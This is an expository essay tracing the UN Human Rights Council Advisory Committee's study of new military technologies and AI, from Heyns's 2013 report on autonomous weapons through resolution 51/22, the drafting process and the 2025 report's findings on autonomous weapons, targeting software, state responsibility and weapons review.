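# The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's study of new military technologies and AI

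## The Council's work on autonomous weapons before 2022, and its request for a study

In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to study how new military technologies affect human rights. The Committee finished its report in July 2025, and the Council debated it that September. These technologies include weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, software that proposes targets to soldiers, and other tools that armies and security forces have begun to use. By 2022 diplomats had spent eight years discussing autonomous weapons in a separate forum on the law of war, and several governments thought the Council should leave the matter to that forum.

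### The Council and its experts

The Council consists of 47 states elected by the UN General Assembly and meets in Geneva. It debates, appoints investigators and passes resolutions, which do not legally bind states. Much of its expertise comes from special rapporteurs, independent individuals it appoints to follow one theme or country. They report to it regularly and speak only for themselves.

The Advisory Committee is a standing group of 18 independent experts, which the Council created in June 2007 by resolution 5/1. In its *Report of the Advisory Committee on its twenty-eighth session* (2022), the Committee describes its role as that of a "think tank". It writes studies when the Council asks for them. It may suggest topics, but it cannot adopt resolutions or decisions, and governments are free to ignore its recommendations. In August 2022, two months before the request, four of its seats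 were empty.

### What the law allows a police officer and a soldier to do

Human rights law sets out states' duties to people in peace and war. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and permits killing that human rights law would otherwise forbid.

A police officer may use force only if it is necessary and in proportion to the threat. Shooting to kill is a last resort, allowed only when a person is about to kill or badly injure someone and nothing milder will stop them. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) draws these conditions from UN policing standards of 1979 and 1990. An officer who meets a man holding a rifle in the street therefore has to judge whether he is raising it and whether he would put it down if told to.

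A soldier who meets the same man during an armed conflict must first decide whether he is an enemy fighter. If he is, the soldier may generally shoot him without warning, even if he is not threatening anyone at that moment, unless he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If the man is a civilian who takes no part in the fighting, he is not a lawful target, even if he is carrying a rifle.

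"Proportionality" means different things in the two cases. For the officer, it means comparing the force with the danger the man poses. For the soldier, it means comparing the expected harm to nearby civilians with the military advantage of the attack, without counting the enemy fighter's own life.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the right to life here, forbids "arbitrary" killing at all times, including in war. On the usual reading, humanitarian law determines what counts as arbitrary in combat. A legal dispute over how far that reading goes underlies much of what follows. A human rights body has little to add about weapons of war if humanitarian law displaces human rights law on the battlefield, but a good deal to add if both apply together.

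### Heyns's report of 2013

The Council first heard the case against autonomous weapons at length from Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then its special rapporteur on unlawful killings. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", which he defined as robotic weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both used that definition, though of the two, only Human Rights Watch wanted a ban.

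Under this definition, people still write the software, set the goals and decide to deploy the weapon, but the machine chooses a particular target at a particular moment. Heyns described a scale from remote-controlled drones, whose pilot is "in the loop", to full autonomy, where the human is "out of the loop". Supervised autonomy is in between, with a person "on the loop" who watches and can override the machine. Heyns distrusted this arrangement because a machine may decide in nanoseconds, on data that the supervisor has no practical way to examine, in which case the supervisor has little real power to override it. He also counted supervised systems as lethal autonomous robotics.

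No army had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, though similar weapons were in service. The US Navy's Phalanx gun automatically detected and engaged incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy sought out and destroyed radar emitters. Humans operated the guard robots in the Korean demilitarised zone, but these also had an "automatic mode". Governments able to build fully autonomous lethal robots said they did not envisage using them. Heyns was not reassured, because armies had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance before arming them.

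Heyns accepted several humanitarian-law arguments for autonomous weapons. He agreed that robots do not act out of revenge or panic, and that they do not rape. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is a threat may shoot to protect himself, while a robot could move closer and fire only after being fired on. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor" to make weapons comply with the law, and Heyns noted that if machines ever complied better than soldiers, states might even have a duty to use them.

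But he noted that the rules also require judgements that might be hard to automate. Telling a fighter from a civilian in a city often means reading intentions, and a machine would struggle to recognise that someone was surrendering. Lawyers explain proportionality through "common sense", "good faith" and the reasonable commander, and it was unclear whether anyone could program these standards into a machine. He concluded that a system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

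Much of that turns on the engineering of 2013, and better sensors and software could weaken it. His other arguments are less exposed.

Away from the battlefield, a machine would have to do the police officer's job in the example above, under the stricter rules, and Heyns thought it "bound" to have difficulty. He expected the question of using such machines there to arise, because the use of drones had already spread easily beyond recognised battlefields, to killing suspected terrorists in places where there might be no armed conflict. He feared that governments would also use armed robots against demonstrators at home.

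Heyns also considered whom to hold responsible. A robot has no moral agency, so a court would have to look to the people around it. The law holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and did nothing, but a commander may not understand a robot's programming well enough to have known what it would do. Many programmers and manufacturers would be involved, and perhaps none of them would understand how all the parts interact. Victims would have to bring any civil suit themselves, and they are often poor and in another country. If none of these people can be held responsible, Heyns argued, nobody is responsible for any death the weapon causes, and the weapon is therefore unlawful. He did not think this outcome certain, because states could assign responsibility in advance, divide it among those involved, or require recordings and a review after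 every lethal use.

Heyns's deepest objection was that it may be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey humanitarian law and save lives on balance. He argued that this applies to enemy soldiers as much as to civilians. He cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who finds in humanitarian law an implicit requirement that a human make the decision to use lethal force. On that view, every death that results from a machine's decision is an arbitrary deprivation of life. Heyns also argued on moral grounds that somebody must make the decision and take responsibility for it, and that machines "lack morality and mortality". Later writers mostly make this argument on the basis of human dignity.

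If the argument holds, the weapon is unacceptable however well it performs. The argument also has a drawback, which supporters of the weapons pointed out at the time. If the machines really were more careful than soldiers, refusing them would mean accepting preventable deaths. Heyns replied that soldiers sometimes show a mercy the law does not require, and that a machine built to the legal minimum never will. That is true, but it leaves open how many lives the possibility of mercy is worth.

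He also worried that war would become easier to start. A government that risks no soldiers faces less resistance at home, so total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. Critics answered that, by the same reasoning, smart bombs and high-altitude bombing would also be wrong. Heyns thought that removing the risk to soldiers entirely was different in kind from reducing it, and he doubted that fighting without that risk could still be called war.

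His proposals were more modest than his arguments. He asked the Council to call on every state to declare a national moratorium until states had agreed an international framework. Each moratorium would cover at least the testing, manufacture, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons. He did not include research, and elsewhere he acknowledged that people are reluctant to regulate scientific study. He also wanted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of experts from law, robotics, military operations and philosophy, which would report within a year. Meanwhile, he argued, those who wished to deploy the weapons should bear the burden of proof. The Council adopted neither the moratoria nor the panel.

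### Drones, the right to life and digital technology, 2014 to 2021

In March 2014 the Council took up armed drones instead, with resolution 25/22. It called on states to ensure that their use of drones in counter-terrorism and military operations complied with international law, including human rights law, and arranged an expert discussion for that September. The resolution did not address Heyns's central worry, since a drone pilot still decides when to fire, but in adopting it the Council treated a weapon of war as its own concern.

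In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, a body separate from the Council, adopted General Comment 36, on the right to life. The Committee's members are independent experts who interpret the Covenant, and their general comments are not binding but carry authority with courts and governments. They wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. According to Human Rights Watch, they concluded that states should not develop such weapons or put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless their use conforms with the right to life. The Committee did not declare the weapons unlawful in themselves, as Asaro's argument would have required, but in effect it put the burden of proof where Heyns had wanted it.

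The Advisory Committee had meanwhile gained some experience with technology in general by producing *Possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies* (2021), a 19-page report on human rights in the digital field. The Council had requested the report in resolution 41/11. The Republic of Korea later asked the Committee to build its military study on the report's recommendations.

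### Why the main talks went elsewhere

Within months of Heyns's report, states took autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The CCW appealed to states because its parties can add protocols on particular weapons, and in 1995 they had banned blinding lasers before any army used them in battle. The major military powers also belong to it, and arms-control diplomats run it. The parties held informal meetings from 2014, agreed in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and first convened it in 2017.

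The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. This reassures states that want few new rules and frustrates those that want a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group's final session, in 2026, left the decision on whether to negotiate a treaty to a review conference that November.

Because the CCW deals with armed conflict, its delegates have mostly asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, though some mentioned human rights law. Policing, border control and the surveillance needed to train such systems did not fit easily into its agenda, and the Advisory Committee set out to fill this gap.

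### Resolution 51/22

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee itself proposed the study in August 2022. It wanted to examine digital technologies that armies had developed but that states used outside armed conflict, in policing, at borders, and against organised crime and terrorism. It gave the example of Frontex, the EU border agency, which had been testing military-grade drones to find and intercept boats carrying migrants and refugees. The Committee left out armed conflict because others in the UN, especially the CCW group, had already addressed it, and it listed eleven earlier UN reports to build on. Panama and Uruguay were among the few states that spoke when the Committee discussed its proposals.

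Seven weeks later both countries were among the six sponsors of a draft resolution, with Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Peru. None of the six was then a member of the Council. They had dropped the words "digital" and "law enforcement" from the title and widened the study to cover new and emerging technologies in the military domain as a whole, including on the battlefield. The study's subject now overlapped with the CCW group's work.

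Austria and Panama led the negotiations through four rounds of informal consultations. The wording still changed between the draft of 30 September, the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), and the final text in the Council's *Report of the Human Rights Council* (2022).

| Point | Draft, 30 September | Adopted text, 7 October |
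|---|---|---|
| Companies | Specific mention of firms that design, make, supply or sell military technology | Business enterprises in general |
| The human role | "human decision-making over the use of force", with the human element central | "the imperative of a human remaining central in the use of force" |
| Source of the danger | "especially certain forms of automated decision-making" | Technologies, some of which rely on data sets, algorithms and machine learning |
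| Armed groups | Risk that they acquire and misuse the technologies | Risk that they acquire them |
| Debates the study must consider | Those on "the applicable legal framework" | Those "within the United Nations system" |

The first four changes are in the sixth, seventh and eighth preambular paragraphs. The Geneva Centre's *Action on Draft Resolutions* (2022) lists all three among the paragraphs that the sponsors revised orally. Russia had raised concerns about these same three paragraphs and withdrew its amendments in return for the revisions. Mexico regretted the loss of a reference to "meaningful human control" from the seventh. That exact phrase is also missing from the draft of 30 September, so either it was removed earlier or Mexico was describing the old wording loosely.

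In the preamble, the Council still acknowledged that human rights law and humanitarian law are "complementary and mutually reinforcing", which is hard to reconcile with the view that one replaces the other in war. It recognised that military use of these technologies may in certain circumstances cause or facilitate violations of both, and noted that systems trained on unrepresentative data can reproduce discrimination and behave unpredictably. It also wanted human rights law to govern data-driven technologies from their conception onwards.

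The Council asked the Committee to examine the human rights implications of "new and emerging technologies" in "the military domain", but defined neither term. The Committee had to take account of discussions elsewhere in the UN and present the study at the Council's sixtieth session, in September 2025. It also had to seek views from states, UN agencies, regional organisations, special rapporteurs, treaty bodies, national human rights institutions, civil society, companies and universities. The Council provided no extra money for this work.

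The Council adopted the resolution without a vote on 7 October 2022. According to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 51st session of the Human Rights Council*, 30 of that session's 41 texts passed by consensus. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, welcomed a "unanimous adoption" in *UN HRC 51* (2022), but this overstates the agreement. Russia distanced itself from the consensus, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2022), the official account of the debate. France announced that it would abstain, though no vote was held.

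Most of the criticism concerned the forum. Russia wanted disarmament bodies to handle the subject, and complained that the key terms had no agreed definitions. India preferred the CCW, and its diplomat called the subject "extraneous to the mandate" of the Council (Permanent Mission of India, *General Comments by India on Consideration of the Resolution*, 2022). Poland feared that the study would undermine the expert group. The United Kingdom agreed that humans must remain responsible for the use of force, but objected that the text blurred the distinction between war and peacetime, and it asked the Committee to coordinate with the group. These complaints had some force against the wider version of the proposal, but would have had little against the Committee's original version, since the CCW does not deal with policing.

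The United States went further into the substance, describing humanitarian law as the *lex specialis* of armed conflict, the specialised rules that take precedence over general ones. It said it knew of no evidence for the dangers in the preamble, and pointed to precision-guided weapons that had let its forces strike with less risk to civilians. It said the Committee should be fact-based and should not "stigmatize technology through speculation". The United States still joined the consensus, as did Poland and the United Kingdom.

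The supporters wanted different things from the study. Paraguay hoped it would clarify who is accountable for violations, and Mexico hoped it would explain the limits and biases of algorithms. Pakistan, which had long called for binding international rules, asked the Committee to say what meaningful human control requires under human rights law. The Committee had just under three years to complete the study, and began by forming a drafting group.

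## How the study was drafted, 2023 to 2025

### The drafting group

The Committee set up the group at its twenty-ninth session, in early 2023, and asked it for an outline and a questionnaire. A year later, 14 of the Committee's 18 members belonged to the group, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-first session* (2024). Buhm-Suk Baek of the Republic of Korea chaired it, and Javier Palummo of Uruguay was its rapporteur, the member who prepares and presents the drafts. The other twelve were Nadia Amal Bernoussi (Morocco), Rabah Boudache (Algeria), Milena Costas Trascasas (Spain), Aldo de Campos Costa (Brazil), Riva Ganguly Das (India), Jewel Major (Bahamas), Vasilka Sancin (Slovenia), Patrycja Sasnal (Poland), Vassilis Tzevelekos (Greece), Catherine Van de Heyning (Belgium), Frans Viljoen (South Africa) and Yue Zhang (China).

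When De Campos Costa's term ended in 2024, Alessandra Devulsky, also from Brazil, took over. Boudache, Ganguly Das and Sasnal were still in the group in February 2025, but they are not among the 11 drafters listed in the finished study, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2025), which gives no reason for their absence.

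None of them worked only on this study. Palummo chaired the whole Committee from February 2024 to February 2025. Eleven of the 14 were also drafting a study on neurotechnology, which the Council had requested the day before this one. The military report's pages on enhancing soldiers' bodies and minds draw on the neurotechnology study and on a 2024 research brief that Costas Trascasas co-wrote.

### Erica Harper's evidence, August 2023

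The Committee considered the outline and the questionnaire at its thirtieth session, scheduled for 7–11 August 2023 in its *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2023). It also heard invited experts, including Erica Harper, head of research at the Geneva Academy, an institute for humanitarian law and human rights. The Academy summarised the talk in *Our Expert Inputs UN Discussion on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies* (2023).

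Harper began with the word "new". Armies had experimented with neuro-weapons since the 1950s, and many of the other technologies were also decades old. The change was that armies were now rapidly building AI and machine learning into tools they already had. The technologies were not purely military either. Doctors had first used neurotechnology to treat patients, and developers had written predictive algorithms for other purposes before anyone used them in autonomous weapons.

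Private companies had also replaced armies as the main developers, which brought down the prices of drones and of headsets that stimulate the brain with a weak electric current. Armed groups and private military companies could now afford these devices too, while police forces and government surveillance agencies were adopting the same technologies.

This makes regulation difficult, because a regulator has to tell a harmless use from a weaponised one while the product keeps changing. Harper wanted to combine human rights standards, AI law, trade controls, self-regulation by companies and international oversight bodies. On her account of the market, a weapons treaty alone would miss a good deal, because much of the technology is on sale before anyone makes a weapon of it. She did not rank these instruments, at least in the Academy's summary, and they are not equally strong. Self-regulation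 depends on restraint by the same companies whose cheap products, by her account, had put military-grade equipment within reach of armed groups.

### The questionnaire and its 22 replies

After the August session, the Committee sent the questionnaire to everyone the Council had told it to consult. It asked for answers by 30 November 2023, according to its *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2025).

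The questionnaire had at least 27 questions. Judging by the answers, the first asked which law applies to these technologies, and the second how states could cooperate to regulate them. Question 4 was about the risks to human rights, question 6 about preventing discrimination, question 17 about the respondent's own work, and question 27 about whether existing law is good enough. Respondents could choose which questions to answer. The Digital Rights Alliance, a network of national human rights institutions, answered six, and the Australian Human Rights Commission five.

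The Committee counted 22 replies and did not separate states from other respondents. That figure somewhat overstates the number of independent replies. According to its *Military Technologies and Human Rights* (2023), the Australian Human Rights Commission sent its own reply and also wrote most of the Alliance's with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Some passages in the two replies are almost identical.

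The 22 replies are too few to show what governments think or what companies do, since the mailing list included 193 UN member states and other bodies. The drafters relied far more on published work. Only two of the report's 76 footnotes cite a reply, one from the Alliance and one from the campaign group Privacy International. The drafters described their method as secondary research combined with an analysis of possible future scenarios. The United States had asked in 2022 for a fact-based study without speculation, and the limited replies made that harder to produce.

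The shortage matters less for autonomous weapons, because the drafters could read the positions that states had already submitted to the CCW expert group and the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on the subject. They had much less material on how armies test new systems, what they require of suppliers, or how often a legal review stops a purchase. Governments and companies hold most of that information, and outside literature is a poor substitute.

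### Privacy International on technology that moves between army and police

Privacy International, which campaigns against excessive surveillance, argued in its *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies* that governments increasingly use the same technologies for military and civilian purposes. Tools pass between the two in both directions, especially for surveillance. Its examples were facial recognition, data analytics and drones.

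An army might buy a facial recognition system for its checkpoints, and the interior ministry might later take it over for use at demonstrations. The software, the database and the errors may all be the same, but a rule that covers only armed conflict would not apply to the second use. Because such systems run on large amounts of personal data, Privacy International held that data protection is essential for military technology too. It also pointed to gaps in domestic regulation.

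It described a growing link between private capital and defence funding. The resulting projects rely on partnerships between governments and firms, and it argued that these raise particular problems for democratic accountability and human rights. It called for more transparency and regulation, and argued that civil society was crucial to achieving them. The call for regulation is hard to reconcile with Harper's hope for self-regulation, though both treated private companies as central.

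The submission supported the Committee's original 2022 idea of following military technology into policing and border control. On this view, almost any data system could qualify as military, which leaves the study with no obvious limit to its scope. The drafters conceded in the final report that they could not define the categories precisely. They made the related point that innovation cannot be confined to the military, citing the summary of an international conference on military technologies and human rights published by the Moroccan institute IRES.

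### The national human rights institutions and Article 36

The Digital Rights Alliance brings together national human rights institutions from 24 countries. These institutions are public bodies that monitor human rights in their own countries. The Alliance's *Protecting Human Rights from Military Technologies* (2023), written by its staff experts, concentrates on lethal autonomous weapons.

They called for a full ban on such weapons "where the technology is incompatible" with international law, including human rights law. States disagree about which weapons, if any, meet that condition. The Alliance gave two main reasons for a ban, both close to Heyns's. Governments may use the weapons outside war, in policing, border control and prisons, and victims may find nobody to hold responsible. The Alliance also warned that judging the weapons only by the law of armed conflict could "set a lowered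 bar", directly answering governments that wanted to leave the subject to the CCW.

The Alliance's most original argument concerned Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. States that have joined the Protocol must check whether a new weapon would be illegal before they use it. The Alliance objected that the article contains no mechanism to hold anyone to account for these reviews. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) went into more detail. A state carries out the review internally and in good faith, and need not disclose the result. A government already at war may see little benefit in examining its new weapons closely. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a review was careful, or whether it took place at all.

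The Australian Commission and the Alliance both proposed that the Council appoint a special rapporteur on new military technologies. The Australian Commission wanted the rapporteur to begin with autonomous weapons, which other rapporteurs had taken up only alongside wider duties. The Alliance also thought an independent international board would probably have to audit military algorithms.

A rapporteur could ask governments about their reviews and publish their answers or refusals. That would be better than silence, but the rapporteur could not force an army to hand over a classified file. The proposed board might go further, though the Alliance did not explain why states would admit the board's auditors. The drafters recommended neither idea. Instead, they recommended a larger oversight role for national human rights institutions, which had asked for a new international watchdog.

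The Alliance asked for an "informed human in the loop", meaning someone trained to know the flaws in the data and the algorithm and encouraged to question the machine's recommendations. It did not think this was enough, and said designers should also ask whether to automate a given function at all.

The two replies are weaker on facts. Both organisations treated autonomous weapons as already in use in Libya and Ukraine, although the Alliance acknowledged that most such weapons still involve a human, if only to switch them on. The Australian Commission's Ukrainian example was the POM-3, a Russian mine whose seismic sensor detects movement within 16 metres. No human decides whom it hits, but that is also true of an ordinary mine, so whether the POM-3 counts as autonomous depends heavily on the definition. For its claim that AI cannot judge proportionality in battle, the Commission relied on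 a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, which is old evidence for a claim about what software can do.

### From the replies to the final text

The Committee discussed the replies on 20 February 2024, at its thirty-first session. Five of its members spoke, as did one state, India. In the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India at the 31st session* (2024), India thanked the Committee for its work in general before stating its reservations about this subject.

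The group was to submit a preliminary draft at the next session, due in August 2024, but the Committee postponed that session to 16–20 December. States, again including India, commented on the draft there. The delay left the drafters two months, instead of about six, to revise the text before the thirty-third session.

The revised draft was dated Thursday, 13 February 2025, and the session opened the following Monday. Palummo presented the draft on the Tuesday, according to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-third session* (2025), so governments had five days at most to prepare a response to the new wording. Only Panama and Austria, which had led the negotiations on resolution 51/22, spoke. None of the governments that had criticised the request in 2022 spoke at this last public discussion.

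The Committee had four other studies to discuss that week. Its timetable set aside 45 minutes on the Thursday for the drafting group to meet in private (UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee, 2025). On 21 February the Committee told the group to finalise the report in light of the discussion and circulate it electronically to all members for approval. The final text is dated 14 July 2025, so nearly five months of editing took place out of public view.

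The journalist Kanaga Raja quoted and paraphrased the February draft in an article for the Third World Network, *HRC’s “think tank” holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February* (2025), which makes it possible to trace some of the editing. Raja concentrated on the passages about the life cycle of the technologies and the gaps in the law.

The drafters kept much of that material. They still called for safeguards at every stage, from development to disposal, and warned that automation may cause people to lose meaningful control over the technology or trust a machine too readily. They also still found that most countries barely regulate these technologies.

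The clearest change is in how the drafters referred to the law. In February they wrote of misuse that violates "International Human Rights Law (IHRL) or International Humanitarian Law (IHL)". By July they had replaced both terms with "international law". They made the same change where they called compliance essential and where they described the obligations that national rules should reflect.

The drafters softened the emphasis in these passages by switching to "international law", but they kept their legal position. Naming humanitarian law and human rights law side by side implies that both apply, while "international law" leaves the relationship open. But the broader term includes both, along with other rules such as those on state responsibility, and the drafters still state elsewhere in the final report that human rights law applies in war as well as in peace. The change may have been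 a diplomatic concession to governments such as the United States, which regard humanitarian law as taking precedence in war, or the drafters may just have preferred one short term to two long ones.

A smaller edit put more emphasis on companies. In February the drafters wrote that dual use, meaning use for both military and civilian purposes, complicates the legal obligations of "states and other actors". In July they wrote that dual use makes it harder to divide responsibility between states and private actors.

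They also qualified their complaint about missing standards. The February draft noted that no international standards spell out what human rights law requires for military technologies. The final version repeats this, but first acknowledges the importance of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard for companies and the states that regulate them. It also credits B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office that helps technology companies apply those principles. A B-Tech representative had addressed the Committee on 19 February, the day after the debate on the military draft, but for a different study, on online violence against women. These additions make the gap look somewhat smaller but don't fill it, because neither the principles nor the project was designed for weapons and neither binds companies.

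## What the 2025 report found

### Why the report covers more than weapons

The UN Human Rights Council had not defined "new and emerging technologies" or "the military domain", so its Advisory Committee wrote its own definitions. The military domain is the environment in which armed forces operate, together with other defence-related activity, and it includes security forces. A technology is new or emerging if it is still in development or has recently entered service. It need not be a weapon, so software that sorts drone footage would qualify, as would an implant that keeps a pilot alert.

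There is a good case for this breadth, because AI can shape people's decisions about whom to watch, suspect and attack before a weapon fires. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), an article on a UN exchange about military AI, describes autonomous weapons as "a narrow subset" of the field and notes the growing attention to decision-support systems.

The drawback is that the boundary between military and civilian technology is blurred, as the drafters conceded. The same model of drone may be used to film weddings or drop grenades, so "military" often describes the user rather than the device. The blurring also matters in combat. Stewart (2025), who advises the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on new technologies of warfare, warned in *The shifting battlefield* that commercial drones, AI and the military use of civilian infrastructure could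 erode the boundary between military and civilian, on which the protection of civilians depends.

### The settled law

Much of the underlying law is uncontroversial. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. The CCW expert group reaffirmed in 2023 that the law covers lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *New technologies of warfare* takes the same position and adds that a state acquiring such weapons must make sure its forces can use them lawfully. Some states that are not party to Additional Protocol I also carry out weapons reviews, although its Article 36 does not bind them.

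The Committee added that states may not suspend the right to life or the ban on ill-treatment, even in war. Whether humanitarian law takes precedence over human rights law in combat is disputed. The Committee called the two complementary, but it did not work through a battlefield case in which they would lead to different results. The report therefore gave governments that had opposed the study on this ground few new arguments to answer.

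### Software that advises soldiers

The 2025 report distinguishes AI that supports a human decision from systems that act with little or no human intervention. A weapon can be autonomous without any machine learning, such as a gun that automatically fires at anything crossing a radar threshold. A program that uses machine learning to rank targets can still leave every decision to fire to a soldier.

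Armies use decision-support systems for intelligence analysis, logistics and battlefield decisions. The Committee accepted that a machine that processes huge amounts of data quickly may outperform human inference in some narrow, predefined situations, such as under great pressure. Its main worry was that many of these systems are "black boxes". A soldier may see a name and a score with no usable explanation of how the software produced them, and can then accept or reject the suggestion but hardly examine it. If the suggestion is wrong, the victim's family will struggle to show why, which weakens their right to a remedy.

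Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that humanitarian law requires qualitative judgements, which these systems replace with statistical inference. Human Rights Watch fears that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall as governments accept a probability instead of a legal assessment. On that view, having a person make the final decision does not solve the problem, because that person may have only the probability to base it on.

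The Committee was fairly hopeful about explainable AI, meaning systems whose outputs people can interpret, and said researchers had made real progress. It also warned that greater transparency can expose private data and weaknesses in a system. This is a serious conflict for an army, because information that helps a victim contest a decision may also help an enemy fool the software. The Committee did not say who should have access to which information.

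The Advisory Committee was even more cautious about human oversight. In the Committee's view, it was an open question whether international law requires such oversight for targeting, detention and the use of weapons, and if so, how much.

### Autonomous weapons

Pakistan had wanted the Committee to say what meaningful human control requires under human rights law. The Committee reported broad agreement that people must keep some control, and listed proposals for securing it: limits on the kinds of target, restrictions on where and how forces use a weapon, and compulsory human supervision. It did not say which of these would be enough.

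The report observed that human rights were largely missing from the expert group's discussions. The chair's 2025 outline of the group's draft text supports this. According to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the draft had five parts: a working characterisation of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability. Human rights law had no heading of its own, although humanitarian law did.

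#### The Martens clause

Some supporters of a ban rely on the Martens clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. (The Arabic version of the Committee's report places it in the same conference's convention on the peaceful settlement of disputes.) Under the clause, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people whom no specific treaty covers. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but these supporters argue that the clause already counts against them if letting a machine choose whom to kill offends humanity and the public conscience.

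The Committee recorded two replies. Many lawyers read the clause as a basis for regulating weapons but not for banning them, and opponents of a ban doubt that it has much legal force. The first reply seems stronger. Under the clause, a government cannot argue that whatever the treaties do not forbid is allowed, but the clause does not specify what is forbidden, and there is no agreed way to measure the public conscience. Supporters can cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but states imposed that ban through a protocol. The clause is a respectable reason to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, though it only weakly supports the claim that the law already prohibits them.

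#### Whether a state answers for what the machine does

Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Soldiers are organs of the state, so what they do in that role counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their orders. These rules assume that a person acted, and the Committee asked whether they are adequate when a weapon selects a target that nobody foresaw.

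States in the expert group had agreed in 2022 that every internationally wrongful act of a state involving these weapons entails its responsibility. This is nearly a truism, because a wrongful act is by definition one for which a state is responsible. The group's chair wrote a more useful draft, which attributed to the state anything its organs, including all members of its armed forces, do with such weapons. Under this approach, the weapon is equipment and the relevant act is the human decision to use it.

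Attribution then becomes fairly easy, but proving a breach does not. Suppose a commander sends a well-tested weapon against a column of tanks, and it hits an ambulance for a reason no one could have foreseen. Humanitarian law forbids directing attacks at civilians, and nobody did that. It also requires feasible precautions, and the commander may have taken them all. The state clearly carried out the attack, yet it may have broken no rule. The Committee came close to this point when it warned that a state's duty to take preventive measures may not be enough to establish responsibility for a system that acts in ways humans cannot predict.

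An ordinary missile with a faulty guidance system raises the same difficulty, though autonomy may make such accidents harder to foresee. One remedy would be to make states pay for serious harm without proof that any individual was at fault, as the lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed with "war torts". The Committee cited Crootof but did not take up the idea. It noted that lawyers have written much more about the criminal responsibility of individuals in this field than about the responsibility of states.

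#### Why these weapons are hard to review

A reviewer can learn most of what matters about an artillery shell by measuring its accuracy and blast on a firing range. An autonomous weapon reacts to its surroundings, so its behaviour in one place is limited evidence of its behaviour in another. Five kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather, five levels of light and ten objects that people commonly carry make 1,250 combinations to test, without counting the ways people might move. A software update may require testing many of them again.

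The Committee therefore called for tests in many scenarios, checks on the training data and the algorithm, and lawyers' involvement from the design stage. It also wanted reviewers to consider human rights law, including the rights to life, privacy and non-discrimination. Article 36 gives some support for this, since it refers to any rule of international law that binds the state, not only humanitarian law. How far a review must go into human rights is still disputed. Heyns asked in 2013 whether a machine's decision to kill can ever be compatible with human rights, and that is still disputed too. The Committee reported that debate without settling it, and accepted that new rules, and if necessary prohibitions, might be needed.

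### The six other areas

The drafters gave less space to the remaining technologies, and much of what they wrote about them is forecast.

Police and border guards already use facial recognition, predictive models and drones that track people from a distance. The Committee warned that facial recognition is prone to misidentifying Indigenous people and people of African descent, especially women. It also saw growing interest in using autonomous weapons for policing and border control. Human Rights Watch also expects governments to use them for these purposes.

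Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and microwave beams, can burn or blind people, or cause severe pain by heating fluids in the body. The 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind permanently but does not cover other directed-energy weapons.

Drugs, implants and brain-computer interfaces might sharpen soldiers' attention or reduce their fatigue. Soldiers under orders cannot easily refuse them, so the 2025 report doubts that consent would be free and calls for a ban on forced use. It also warns that interrogators could use brain-computer interfaces in ways that amount to torture without physical violence.

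Cognitive warfare means trying to control what opponents think and perceive in order to change what they do. Armies have long practised deception, but AI makes it possible to aim disinformation at far more people, including civilians. The Committee saw this as a threat to privacy, freedom of opinion and mental integrity, though it offered little evidence on how well such campaigns work.

AI combined with biotechnology could give malicious groups easier access to sensitive knowledge and make a deliberate outbreak harder to recognise and trace. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, whatever technology is used to make them, but violations are hard to detect and the ban is hard to enforce.

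States with nuclear weapons appeared to use AI mainly for early warning, intelligence and decision support. The concern is that a system could classify a false alarm as an attack, and that its speed would leave officers little time to question the result. The Committee did not report any state handing the launch decision to modern AI, so this concern is also about where present uses could lead.

### How good the evidence is

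The Committee worked mainly from published sources and did no field investigation or testing. It examined no named weapon or attack in the pages on AI and autonomous weapons, although journalists had by then published detailed accounts of AI in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

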